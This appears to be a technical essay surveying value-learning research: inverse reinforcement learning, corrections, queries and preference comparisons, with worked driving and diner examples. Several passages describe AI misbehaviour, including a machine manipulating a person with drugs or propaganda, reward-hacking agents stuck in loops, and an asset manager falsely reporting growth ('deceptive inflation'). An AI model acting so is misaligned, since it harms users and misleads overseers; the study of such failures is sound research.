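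Another approach is to examine how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read her decision procedure and found that she calls when the cards give her a better than even chance of winning, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

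Wrongly dividing a policy into values and planning is especially dangerous if a machine can change what people do. Suppose it could use drugs or propaganda to make someone pursue a goal that is very easy to achieve. One explanation that fits her behaviour is that her values are unchanged and the machine has overridden them. Another is that she is still perfectly rational, and her reward function has always favoured that goal in those circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even if the machine gives the second explanation only a small probability, overriding her could maximise its expected reward.

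### Learning biases from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to infer a person's biases along with her values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that compares many possible models of a person. The models differ in what she wants, what she believes, how steeply she discounts delayed rewards, how noisy her choices are, and whether she foresees her own changes of mind. The program starts with uniform probabilities over a limited range of possibilities and updates them using observations of a person walking to lunch.

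In one test, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, she took a long detour that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model that doesn't allow for this kind of inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, since the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this isn't clearly a majority.

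This result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the program allows for only certain kinds of people. None of them systematically picks whatever she likes least, so the reversed pair never comes up. The test also measures success against human judgement, which already includes normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues want later work to find an alternative standard.

People may also have biases that nobody thought to put in the program. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner itself. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including perfect planners, impatient ones and overconfident ones, with and without random noise. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and the learner received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues scored the learner by planning as well as possible with its inferred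 rewards and measuring the true reward earned as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the learner treated the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it was perfect | 67.0 |
| Assumed that it was noisily rational | 79.7 |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4 |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 2.6 |

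The last row shows the theorem's practical effect. Without an initial assumption that the demonstrators planned well, the network inferred almost worthless rewards. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the version that initially assumed near-perfect planning. For the perfect demonstrator, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the other version. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that a learner has found somebody's values.

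The two successful versions both relied on a normative assumption, either that people are nearly rational or that the designers already know what they want in some tasks. They also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. Even with these assumptions, the network's own errors lowered its score. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the perfect demonstrator was 98.1, compared with 86.9 for the network that learned from known rewards. They conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the networks they had. They didn't test the method on real people.

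A bias can be helpful if the learner already understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which a rational person would move away from a hole whatever her reward function. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so her choice reveals which reward she values more. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds a similar benefit from uncertainty when a person makes yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts and her preferences amount to a trade-off between two kinds of error. Under certain conditions, a learner can identify that trade-off exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

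### How accurate the assumed planner has to be

Any planner that designers assume will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they work out how much harm a small mistake can do. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 the reward functions have almost nothing in common.

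They prove that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, however slight the error, it has no guarantee of getting closer to the truth than a distance of 0.5. The petrol stations from the previous section show why. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding a potential of any size leaves behaviour unchanged, so a learner that assumes 0.9 could settle on a reward function with a potential of 10,000 at a petrol station. If the driver's discount factor is really 0.91, a quick visit lowers her total reward under that function by 100, because 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.91 × 10,000 = −100.

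A small error about the environment has the same effect. Suppose the learner estimates that the mountain road is icy 50 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 51 per cent. If the reward is 1 + k for a clear road and 1 − k for an icy one, the average reward is 1 under the learner's estimate but 1 − 0.02k in reality, which is −19 when k is 1,000.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. With β = 1, a noisy driver who values one road 0.01 more than another takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. That preference may be a strong one, because a driver who cares a hundred times as much and has a β of 0.01 would produce the same frequencies. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with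 the reward function, no limit on the size of such errors, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1.

A wrong value of β does no damage on this measure, because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not how they rank policies.

These results describe worst cases, and some depend on reward functions with enormous potentials or extreme values of k. Designers could exclude such functions, but Skalse and Abate warn that designers would have to be sure the true reward function was not among them.

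Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too prove that a tiny error in the assumed planner can ruin the inference, but their proof uses a demonstrator whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They then add a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes her switch. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

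They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, but its estimate improved steadily as its model of their play became more accurate.

The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, and in their experiments the learner has to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. These restrictions rule out huge potentials. A more accurate planner therefore helps when designers already know most of what somebody wants, but ambitious value learning starts without that knowledge.

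### Why negative examples of behaviour don't help

Unlike Gold, Armstrong and Mindermann start with a learner that already knows the person's whole policy. This includes what she would never do, so negative examples of her behaviour add no information. A learner that overcame Gold's obstacle and could identify every act a person would perform would still face the whole problem of separating her values from her mistakes in planning.

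Only a normative assumption can separate a diner who likes cake and plans well from one who likes salad and always picks the option they like less. As with the mountain road, this is true even if the hypothesis class contains only these two candidates.

If the diner says afterwards that the cake was a mistake, a learner can conclude that she had wanted the salad only if it assumes that people are usually honest, and usually right, about their own mistakes. It needs this assumption because speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that makes her pick the wrong dish could also make her say the wrong thing about it.

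## Corrections and labelled failures

Telling a machine "not that" can remove the obstacle that Gold found. But it doesn't separate a person's values from her planning mistakes, because speaking is behaviour too.

Suppose again that people permit either every act (E) or every act except some act n (Eₙ), but that the teacher now labels each act she shows as permitted or forbidden. The learner can guess E until she labels an act n as forbidden, and then guess Eₙ. If E is true, the learner is right from the start. If Eₙ is true, an unhelpful teacher can delay showing act n, but a complete presentation must eventually include it with its label, and the learner is right from then on.

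The same approach works if people forbid up to k acts. The learner guesses that the forbidden acts are exactly those the teacher has labelled forbidden so far, so it changes its guess at most k times, and it doesn't need to know k. If the learner knows only that people forbid one or two acts, it can't succeed from approved acts alone, but with labels it needs at most two corrections. If people may forbid any finite number of acts, the learner still settles on the right rule, though nobody can say in advance how many corrections it will need.

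Most real prohibitions cover infinitely many acts, so the learner has to generalise from the labels it has seen. If the candidate rules form a numbered list, it can guess the first rule that fits all those labels. Any earlier wrong rule differs from the true one on some act, and the learner drops that rule when the teacher labels the act. If the true rule is number i, the learner changes its guess at most i − 1 times. If it saw only approved acts, a learner using this method could keep guessing a rule that permits too much forever.

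Labels are no longer enough if any set of acts might be the forbidden one. Suppose the teacher labels the acts in numerical order, and the learner makes one guess for each finite list of labels. There are only countably many such lists but uncountably many sets of acts, so the learner never guesses most of the possible rules.

### Checking whether a machine breaks the rule

Designers might settle for checking a machine's conduct without learning the rule themselves. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi and colleagues ask when a program can determine whether a language model ever produces false statements. To apply their setup to conduct, let K be the set of acts people permit and G the set of acts the machine might do. The detector sees examples from K that eventually include every act in it, and it can check whether any particular act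 is in G. After each example, it states whether every act in G is also in K, and it succeeds if it is wrong only finitely many times.

They prove that a countable class of rules has a successful detector exactly when the class is learnable in the limit from positive examples. In the running example, a machine that does every act breaks the rule unless E is true, so a detector that eventually judged this machine correctly would also reveal whether people forbid anything. A learner could guess E whenever the detector reported no violation and follow the cautious strategy otherwise. This learner would succeed on a class that no learner can learn, so the detector can't exist.

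The general proof treats each candidate rule as if it were a machine to be checked. The teacher's examples eventually eliminate any candidate that forbids something people permit, and the detector eventually eliminates any that permits something people forbid. From some point on, the first candidate on the list to survive both tests is the true rule. For the converse, a learner that has identified the rule can compare it with the machine's conduct on longer and longer lists of acts. So although a machine can eventually learn to act acceptably under any countable class of rules, a detector with the same evidence may never determine whether another machine acts acceptably.

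With complete labelled examples, detection becomes possible for every countable class. The detector reports a failure once the teacher has labelled as forbidden some act that the machine might do, which eventually happens if the machine would break the rule. The detector doesn't use the list of candidate rules, so it works even if the prohibitions are completely unrelated. A report is final because one such act is enough to show that the machine would break the rule. If there is no report yet, the machine might still break the rule, because the teacher may not have reached the relevant act.

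Karbasi and colleagues read these results as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The results show why information about failures is valuable, but the theorem assumes that the teacher eventually labels every act and never makes a mistake. Real raters judge a small sample and often say only which of two answers is better. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs, whether it can cope with wrong labels, and whether other kinds of feedback would work. They also call negative examples "fundamentally necessary", but this is true only for classes that fail Angluin's condition, since approved acts are enough for the others.

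### When some labels are missing

A teacher who reports some failures but never confirms that anything is safe may not help the learner much. Anastasopoulos and colleagues study a learner with roughly this kind of teacher. The teacher labels examples of the target language as valid and examples of the harmful language as harmful. The two languages may overlap, so a string labelled valid may still be harmful. A string in neither language gets no label.

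Their proof that safe identification can fail uses sets of integers, but a driving example has the same structure. Suppose overtaking is harmful within a certain distance of a school gate, measured in whole metres. The learner doesn't know the distance, and overtaking may be harmful everywhere. For every distance, the teacher eventually says that overtaking there is a valid manoeuvre, which tells the learner nothing about harm. She also says that overtaking at 1 metre is harmful, then waits until the learner concludes that it is safe from 2 metres onwards. She then reveals that 2 metres is harmful too, waits until the learner concludes that overtaking is safe from 3 metres onwards, and so on.

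If at some stage the learner never draws the expected conclusion, the demonstrator reveals no more harmful distances, and the learner never identifies the safe ones. If the learner always draws the expected conclusion, the demonstrator keeps revealing harmful distances forever. Overtaking is then harmful at every distance, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

This is Gold's argument with harmful acts in place of sentences. Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure to strings that get neither label, but their construction has no such strings, because every string is valid. The learner lacks a label that means "safe". If the teacher eventually confirmed that overtaking at 51 metres was safe, the learner could rule out that overtaking was harmful at every distance. It could then keep raising its estimate of the limit until the teacher had no more harmful distances to show.

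Under the theorem, safe identification is still possible for some collections of languages. For example, if the only possible limits were 50 and 100 metres, the learner could guess 50 until the teacher reported harm at a greater distance.

The same paper considers *safe generation*, in which the learner must produce new strings that are valid and harmless. If only finitely many such strings exist, the learner must, from some point on, always report that it has no string to produce. Generation from positive examples is possible for every countable class, but no algorithm can generate safely for every pair of collections.

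To prove this, Anastasopoulos and colleagues show how a learner could use a safe generator to identify languages. To compare two candidates A and B, the learner runs the generator with A as the valid language and B as the harmful one. If the generator can't produce a string that is in A but outside B, the learner concludes that A lies inside B. Repeating this test lets it place smaller candidates ahead of any larger ones that contain them. As examples arrive, the learner discards the candidates that don't fit, and eventually the first one left is the true language. A generator that worked for every pair of collections would therefore make every countable class identifiable, which contradicts Gold's theorem.

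The test gives the wrong answer if A contains only finitely many strings outside B, a case the proof doesn't cover. The running example is such a case, since E permits only one act that Eₙ forbids. The general conclusion doesn't depend on that case, though. We could give every act infinitely many versions, such as overtaking the tractor on each future day, and have people permit or forbid all versions of an act together. Nested rules would then differ on infinitely many versions, and the class would still be unlearnable.

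This impossibility also applies to only some collections. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe generation is possible if every candidate for the valid language contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for the harmful one. The learner can then take a narrow view of what is valid and a broad view of what is harmful, and still have strings to generate. Safe generation is also possible if only finitely many valid strings are harmful, because the learner eventually moves past them. They conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can make the problem unsolvable.

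### Asking before acting

*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees approved acts and can also ask, at each step, whether people permit one act of its choice. By asking about every act in turn, the learner can collect a complete set of labelled examples without waiting for a teacher to mention each act. It can therefore identify the rule in any countable class of rules.

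They are mainly interested in a less demanding task, in which the learner has to name an infinite set of acts that people permit but may leave out other permitted acts. They call a learner *stable* if it eventually stops changing this set, and *certifiable* if it can also determine from its observations that the set contains only permitted acts.

In the running example, no learner is stable if it sees only approved acts. Any set it settled on after seeing finitely many of them would be infinite, so it would include an unseen act, which might be the exception. A learner that can ask questions can start with the set of all odd-numbered acts and ask about every act in numerical order. If it learns that people forbid an odd-numbered act, it switches to the even-numbered ones. There is at most one exception, so it never has to switch again.

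Questions can't always make the learner certain. If E is true, every answer is yes, and after any number of answers some other act might still be the exception. The learner then has a perfectly good set of acts but can never know this. It can become certain only by finding an exception. The table compares this class with the one in which the learner knows that people forbid exactly one act.

| What the learner knows | Approved acts only | Approved acts and questions |
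|---|---|---|
| People forbid exactly one act | Settles on a permitted set but is never certain | Settles and becomes certain |
| People forbid one act or none | May never settle on a permitted set | Settles, but becomes certain only if there is an exception |

Mansouri and colleagues also prove that questions can always make a learner certain about a class only if some learner can settle on a permitted set for that class without asking any.

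A helpful teacher can also choose her examples. For any countable class, there is a learner that needs only one well-chosen example before all its proposals are acceptable. In the running example, if act n is the exception, the teacher can show act n + 1 to a learner that always moves on to higher-numbered acts.

Good teaching helps much less with identifying the rule from approved acts alone. In one class of languages over two symbols that Mansouri and colleagues use, each language contains either every string or every string except one, which has fewer than l symbols. To identify the language of all strings, the learner has to see every string that might have been missing, and there are 2ˡ − 1 of them. If l is 20, that is 1,048,575 examples, and no choice of examples can reduce the number. A learner that receives labels can start by guessing that nothing is missing, and it will change its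 guess at most once.

### Correcting a machine's goals

A correction, such as the driving instructor pressing the dual-control brake, can be evidence about a reward function even if it doesn't label any act as forbidden.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies corrections of this sort. A machine performs a series of tasks for one person. It knows the reward function for each task, such as a reward for completing a parallel park, but it has to learn the person's general concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers, which apply to every task. If it doesn't learn them, it might park perfectly while boxing in the cars on either side.

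For each task, the machine proposes a policy. The person accepts it if its expected reward, by her standards, is within a small ε of the best possible. Otherwise she objects and shows the machine what she would have done. The aim is to limit the total number of objections, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

These objections can resolve some of the ambiguity that ordinary demonstrations leave. In the earlier example, the driver's reward is 1 + k on a clear mountain road and 1 − k on an icy one, and her summer driving fits every value of k. Suppose the machine guesses that k is 0 when it is really 9. The mistake does no harm in summer, because the machine takes the mountain road, as she would, and she has no reason to object. In winter it takes the same road and does 3.5 worse than it would have in the valley. She objects and takes the valley road, so the machine learns that k is greater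 than 2.

#### How the mistake bound works

The machine treats each possible reward function for the person's general concerns as a point with d coordinates, one for the reward of each state except a reference state. It can set the reference state's reward to zero because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best. The machine tracks an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains the true reward function. It plans as if the function at the centre were the true one.

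If the person objects, her behaviour is better than the machine's by more than ε under the true reward function. It is no better under the reward function at the ellipsoid's centre, because the machine chose the best policy for that function. The machine can therefore cut the ellipsoid through its centre and discard the half that doesn't favour her behaviour. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and plans with the reward function at the new centre.

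Each correction multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because no correction ever rules out reward functions within ε/2 of the true one in every coordinate. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible one shows that the machine makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, if each reward lies between −1 and 1. This grows roughly as d² log(d/ε). With 11 states and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,570 mistakes, and with 101 states it is about 168,000. If the rewards depend on a few features, such as speed and distance from pedestrians, d is the number of features and the number of states doesn't matter.

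Some mistakes are unavoidable, because Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make a number of them proportional to d log(1/ε). If every prohibition were a separate, unrelated feature, d would grow with the number of prohibitions, and a machine that faced unlimited prohibitions would again have no bound on its mistakes.

#### What the bound assumes

For the bound to hold, the person's general concerns must stay the same from task to task. The machine must know the effects of every action in every task, so that it is uncertain only about those concerns. The person must also notice every loss greater than ε and respond with behaviour that is optimal by her own standards. The bound therefore does not cover planning errors. If she objects because she misjudges a policy's consequences, the machine may discard the true reward function and never recover it.

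The algorithm also doesn't guarantee that the machine will identify the reward function. If the adversary sets the same task every day, the machine can copy the person's first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about what she wants. It can still make a mistake on an unfamiliar task after years without one. If no possible task could make the machine err again, it would have identified the reward function to within ε in every coordinate, but it can't ensure this when somebody else chooses the tasks.

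People usually judge what a machine does on one occasion, which may turn out well or badly by luck, because they can't see its whole policy. Amin and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the person watches for a bad action and takes over from the state where the machine erred. If she started from the beginning instead, she might never reach that state. Because a single run is weak evidence, the machine collects a batch of corrections before each cut, which multiplies the bound by a factor proportional to 1/ε² (10,000 when ε = 0.01).

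### The price of a correction

A theoretical learner drops a rule when a label contradicts it, but a trained model may not learn from the correction. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models that perform tasks by writing calls to software tools. After a call failed, the record of the call and its error message made every model more likely to write the same call again. When the models always chose the most probable next piece of text, they exactly repeated the failed call on 19 per cent of the test items, although they had never written it before the failed attempt. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the transcript, regardless of the content of the message that followed.

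A person also has to notice a failure before they can correct or label it. Amin and colleagues say that if a person doesn't realise a policy is worse than it could be, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable for a slightly dull route home, but less so for a driving style that wears out the brakes and causes a crash a year later. A machine that treats silence as approval will record that driving style as acceptable.

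Even a prompt correction may come too late. The bound for repeated tasks limits the number of mistakes but not their severity, which can range from a loss just above ε to the worst outcome the task allows. In the running example, a learner that guesses E and acts on it might get its only correction after passing the stopped school bus.

The machine can avoid this if the teacher describes forbidden acts in advance, or if it asks before acting. But the teacher may not think of the act that matters, and a machine that asks about a list of acts one by one may reach it too late. Asking about every possible act is no quicker than watching them all. The machine could instead ask only about the act it is about to do. As long as the answers were right, it would never break the rule in the running example, but somebody would have to approve every new act first.

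## Comparisons between outcomes

People can compare outcomes more easily than they can label or score them. For example, a passenger may know that today's drive was better than yesterday's without being able to say whether it was acceptable.

A comparison also shows which option the person rejected, whereas the learner must infer this from a demonstration. Both options can come from situations that nobody has demonstrated. For example, a good driver who avoids skids never demonstrates how she would handle one, but she can watch two simulated skids and say which ended better.

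### An order without a line

Suppose a passenger ranks three drives from best to worst. She may find all three acceptable, only the best two, only the best one, or none of them. The ranking is the same in all four cases, so it can't show which drives, if any, she finds acceptable.

Comparisons may not work as well as labels, because people like some permitted acts more than others. In the running example, people permit every act (E) or every act except act n (Eₙ). If they rank act 7 below everything else, they may forbid it or merely find it dull. E and E₇ can then produce the same comparisons, which makes them unidentifiable even if they are the only two candidates. If people liked all permitted acts equally, comparisons would work as well as labels in this example. The learner could guess E until somebody ranked one act below another, and then guess that the lower act was the exception.

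This causes trouble in best-of-N sampling, a common method in which a language model writes N answers and a learned reward function picks the best. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that the chosen answer may be the least bad of N unacceptable ones. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

They suggest letting raters choose "none of these". If P(y) is the probability that a rater chooses answer y and P(none) is the probability that she rejects everything on offer, the reward is

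R(y) = ln P(y) − ln P(none).

A positive reward means that raters are more likely to accept the answer than reject it. If raters see a single answer and accept it 73 per cent of the time, its reward is about 1, and if they accept it 27 per cent of the time, its reward is about −1. The standard can vary with the question, since people forgive more in a poem than in a statement of fact. Rho and Lee used this reward to check answers in small batches and stop once one was good enough. With a strict threshold, 70 per cent fewer unacceptable answers got through.

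The new option works because it adds a labelled failure. A rater who picks it marks every answer in the set as unacceptable. Some data already contain this information. Rho and Lee mention a dataset in which raters could mark both answers as invalid, but its developers removed those cases before training.

### Choosing well when a good option exists

A machine doesn't need to know where the line between acceptable and unacceptable options lies if it knows that at least one option is acceptable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that receives several answers to each question from an existing model and has to pick a good one. The training data label each answer as good or bad rather than comparing answers, but the learner uses these labels to learn to pick the good answer from a pair containing one good and one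 bad.

The learner then compares every pair of answers to a new question and picks the answer with the most wins. Suppose that B of the answers are bad and that the learner correctly judges every pair with one good and one bad answer. Each good answer beats all the bad ones, so it wins at least B times. A bad answer can beat only other bad answers, so it wins at most B − 1 times. The answer the learner picks is therefore good.

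Whether this can work depends on the class of candidate reward functions. The class *shatters* a set of d pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair are to the same question, if for each of the 2ᵈ ways of picking one answer from every pair, some candidate counts all the picked answers as good and all the others as bad. The *alignment dimension* is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Here "learnable" means that, for any error rate the designers choose, some fixed number of training examples is very likely to be enough, whichever candidate is true.

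This sense of "learnable" differs from Gold's. With acts in place of answers, the class in the running example has an alignment dimension of 1, because no rule that forbids at most one act can forbid an act in each of two separate pairs. The class is therefore learnable in the new sense, although approved acts alone can't identify the rule. If rules may forbid any finite number of acts, the alignment dimension is infinite, so no fixed number of examples is enough, but a learner that eventually sees a label for every act settles on the right rule.

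The guarantee requires the existing model to give a good answer with probability at least γ. If γ is 0.1 and the designers accept a failure rate of 1 per cent, 53 answers per question are enough. If the model never gives a good answer, a bad answer still wins the tournament. Hanneke and colleagues leave open what happens when answers vary in quality and the data are actual comparisons.

### What comparisons reveal about rewards

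Skalse and colleagues work out what a learner can infer from unlimited comparisons. A judge watches two clips, each a record of states and actions, and says which she prefers. A noisy judge chooses by the same formula as the noisy driver, applied to each clip's total discounted reward. A perfect judge always prefers the clip with the higher total.

Demonstrations by a noisy driver left two ambiguities: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Noisy comparisons of clips remove both. In the mountain road example, a clear road is worth 1 + k and an icy one 1 − k, and summer driving fits every k because the driver can't choose the weather. But a judge can compare a clear crossing with an icy one. If β is 1, she prefers the clear crossing half the time when k is 0 and 88 per cent of the time when k is 1. The machine can therefore learn k from summer clips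 and use it to drive her in winter.

Comparing clips removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because clips can stop anywhere. In the petrol station example, shaping added 9 to the reward for driving in and subtracted it later. A clip that ends on arrival includes the gain but not the loss, so the judge's answer shows whether she actually likes arriving at petrol stations. If the clips cover complete journeys, the gain and loss cancel and the ambiguity returns.

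| Data | What stays open, however much there is |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a noisy driver | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete journeys | Potential shaping that gives every starting point the same potential |
| Perfect comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are positive, negative or zero |
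| Perfect comparisons of complete journeys | At least the scale and the same potential shaping |
| Perfect comparisons of gambles between complete journeys | The scale and the same potential shaping |

None of these sources provides information about events that can't happen in the training environment, where the judge's clips come from. If the mountain road never floods there, the reward for a flooded road can be anything.

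The entry "nothing" also holds only if the judge is willing to compare clips of different lengths, and even a single event with an empty clip in which nothing happens. If all the clips were equally long, adding the same constant to every reward would leave her choices unchanged. The empty clip fixes this constant, but it doesn't supply the missing line, since an event can be better than nothing and still fall short of what people find acceptable.

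A perfect judge, like a perfect driver, reveals less than a noisy one. Suppose she ranks a clear mountain road above the valley road, and the valley road above an icy mountain road. The three could be worth 10, 0 and −8, or 10, 0 and −12. At even odds of ice, the mountain road is worth 1 on average in the first case and −1 in the second, so it is better than the valley road only in the first. Her ranking of single journeys doesn't show which road the machine should take in summer, although watching her drive for a day might. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two sources each resolve some ambiguity that the other doesn't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either one alone.

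### Whether noise measures importance

Noisy comparisons do better only because the learner knows the exact formula behind the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't reveal how strong a preference is, and that measuring how often the judge makes each choice requires showing her the same pair many times.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the formula describes people. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are nearly equal, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, too few to measure a frequency.

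Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the best available language model from data that records only which answer won each comparison. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each, so the worse model wins two of the three comparisons.

They therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on wins and losses. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that wins and losses lack, but weaker evidence that the amounts measure what matters, because the raters didn't have to pay the sums they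 named.

When the formula is wrong, the learned scores also depend on which comparisons the designers collected. With β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that standard training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the judge's actual choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

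Suppose a passenger chooses route A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time. No set of scores can represent this cycle. If the designers collect all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives the routes equal scores. If they never ask about A and C, the best fit puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C. It predicts that she will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, but she does so only 27 per cent of the time.

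### The judge's own mistakes

Comparisons are also human behavior, so they raise the same planner problem as demonstrations, with a judge in place of the planner. A judge who picks the better clip under a reward function R gives the same answers as one who picks the worse clip under −R, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. The learner again needs an assumption about how the judge turns her values into answers.

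Less extreme assumptions can matter just as much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares different ways for a learner to interpret the same set of human comparisons. When the learner assumed that people preferred the clip with the higher total reward, its policy scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible. When it assumed that people preferred the clip that came closer to the best possible behaviour, its policy scored 0.999. Both figures come from a single batch of data.

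### Mistaking means for ends

A judge may prefer a clip because of what it leads to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a learner can go badly wrong if it doesn't account for this.

Their example has three states, which could represent a woman being at home, in a ferry queue, or on an island she loves visiting. On each day at home, she has a small chance ε of getting a place in the queue for the next day. From the queue she can go to the island, and then she has to go home. A day at home has a reward of 0, an unpleasant day in the queue −1, and a day on the island M. Each day, a machine decides whether she tries to move on or stays where she is.

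Let ε be 1/15 and M be 20. If she always moves on, she spends an average of 15 days at home for every day in the queue and day on the island. She earns an average of 19 every 17 days, or about 1.12 a day, which is the most she can get. The *value* of a state is how much more she earns in total by starting there rather than at home, if she follows this policy from then on.

| State | Reward | Value |
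|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Queue | −1 | 16.8 |
| Island | 20 | 18.9 |

The queue has a low reward but a high value, because the island comes next. Suppose she judges short clips, each showing one move from the same starting point. She prefers a clip that ends in the queue to one that ends at home, because she is thinking about the island. The learner uses the standard method, which assumes she is comparing only the rewards in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learner recovers the values and treats them as rewards.

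The machine now counts each day in the queue as worth 16.8. If it took her to the island whenever it could, its total would be 16.8 + 18.9 every 17 days, or about 2.1 a day. So it keeps her in the queue forever, where her true reward is −1 a day, the worst average any policy can produce. With this ε, it does the same for any M above about 1.08.

Suppose the machine partly confuses the value with the reward, so that the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value. With these numbers, the machine keeps her in the queue once the value has a weight of about 13 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the weight, the machine does this if the island is good enough and places in the queue are rare enough.

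Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it does no harm because it deducts that reward if the agent stays where it is or moves away. The confused learner's reward has no such deduction, so the machine can collect the reward for progress every day without making progress.

Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from earlier research, trained on a learned reward function, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. It learns that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is good, so it repeats this forever instead of curing the patient, who would then stop coming.

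The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in other settings where the best states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding state that leads to them is easy to stay in, but they haven't proved this in general. They also think real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. Nobody yet knows how often the confusion does serious harm outside games.

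### Judges who misperceive what happened

A judge can also be wrong about what the clips show. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an early experiment in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. It also describes a system that manages a user's assets and tells her they are growing when they are not. If she sees only these reports, she will prefer that system. Training on her comparisons then rewards making results look better than they are, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*.

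If the designers know what the judge believed, they can correct for her mistaken beliefs. Suppose a car scrapes two parked cars, but the camera shows only one scrape, and the judge's choices imply that she rates this clip 3 units worse than a clean drive. If the learning algorithm treats her as having seen both scrapes, it will estimate that each makes a drive 1.5 units worse, instead of the 3 units it would estimate if it accounted for what she saw.

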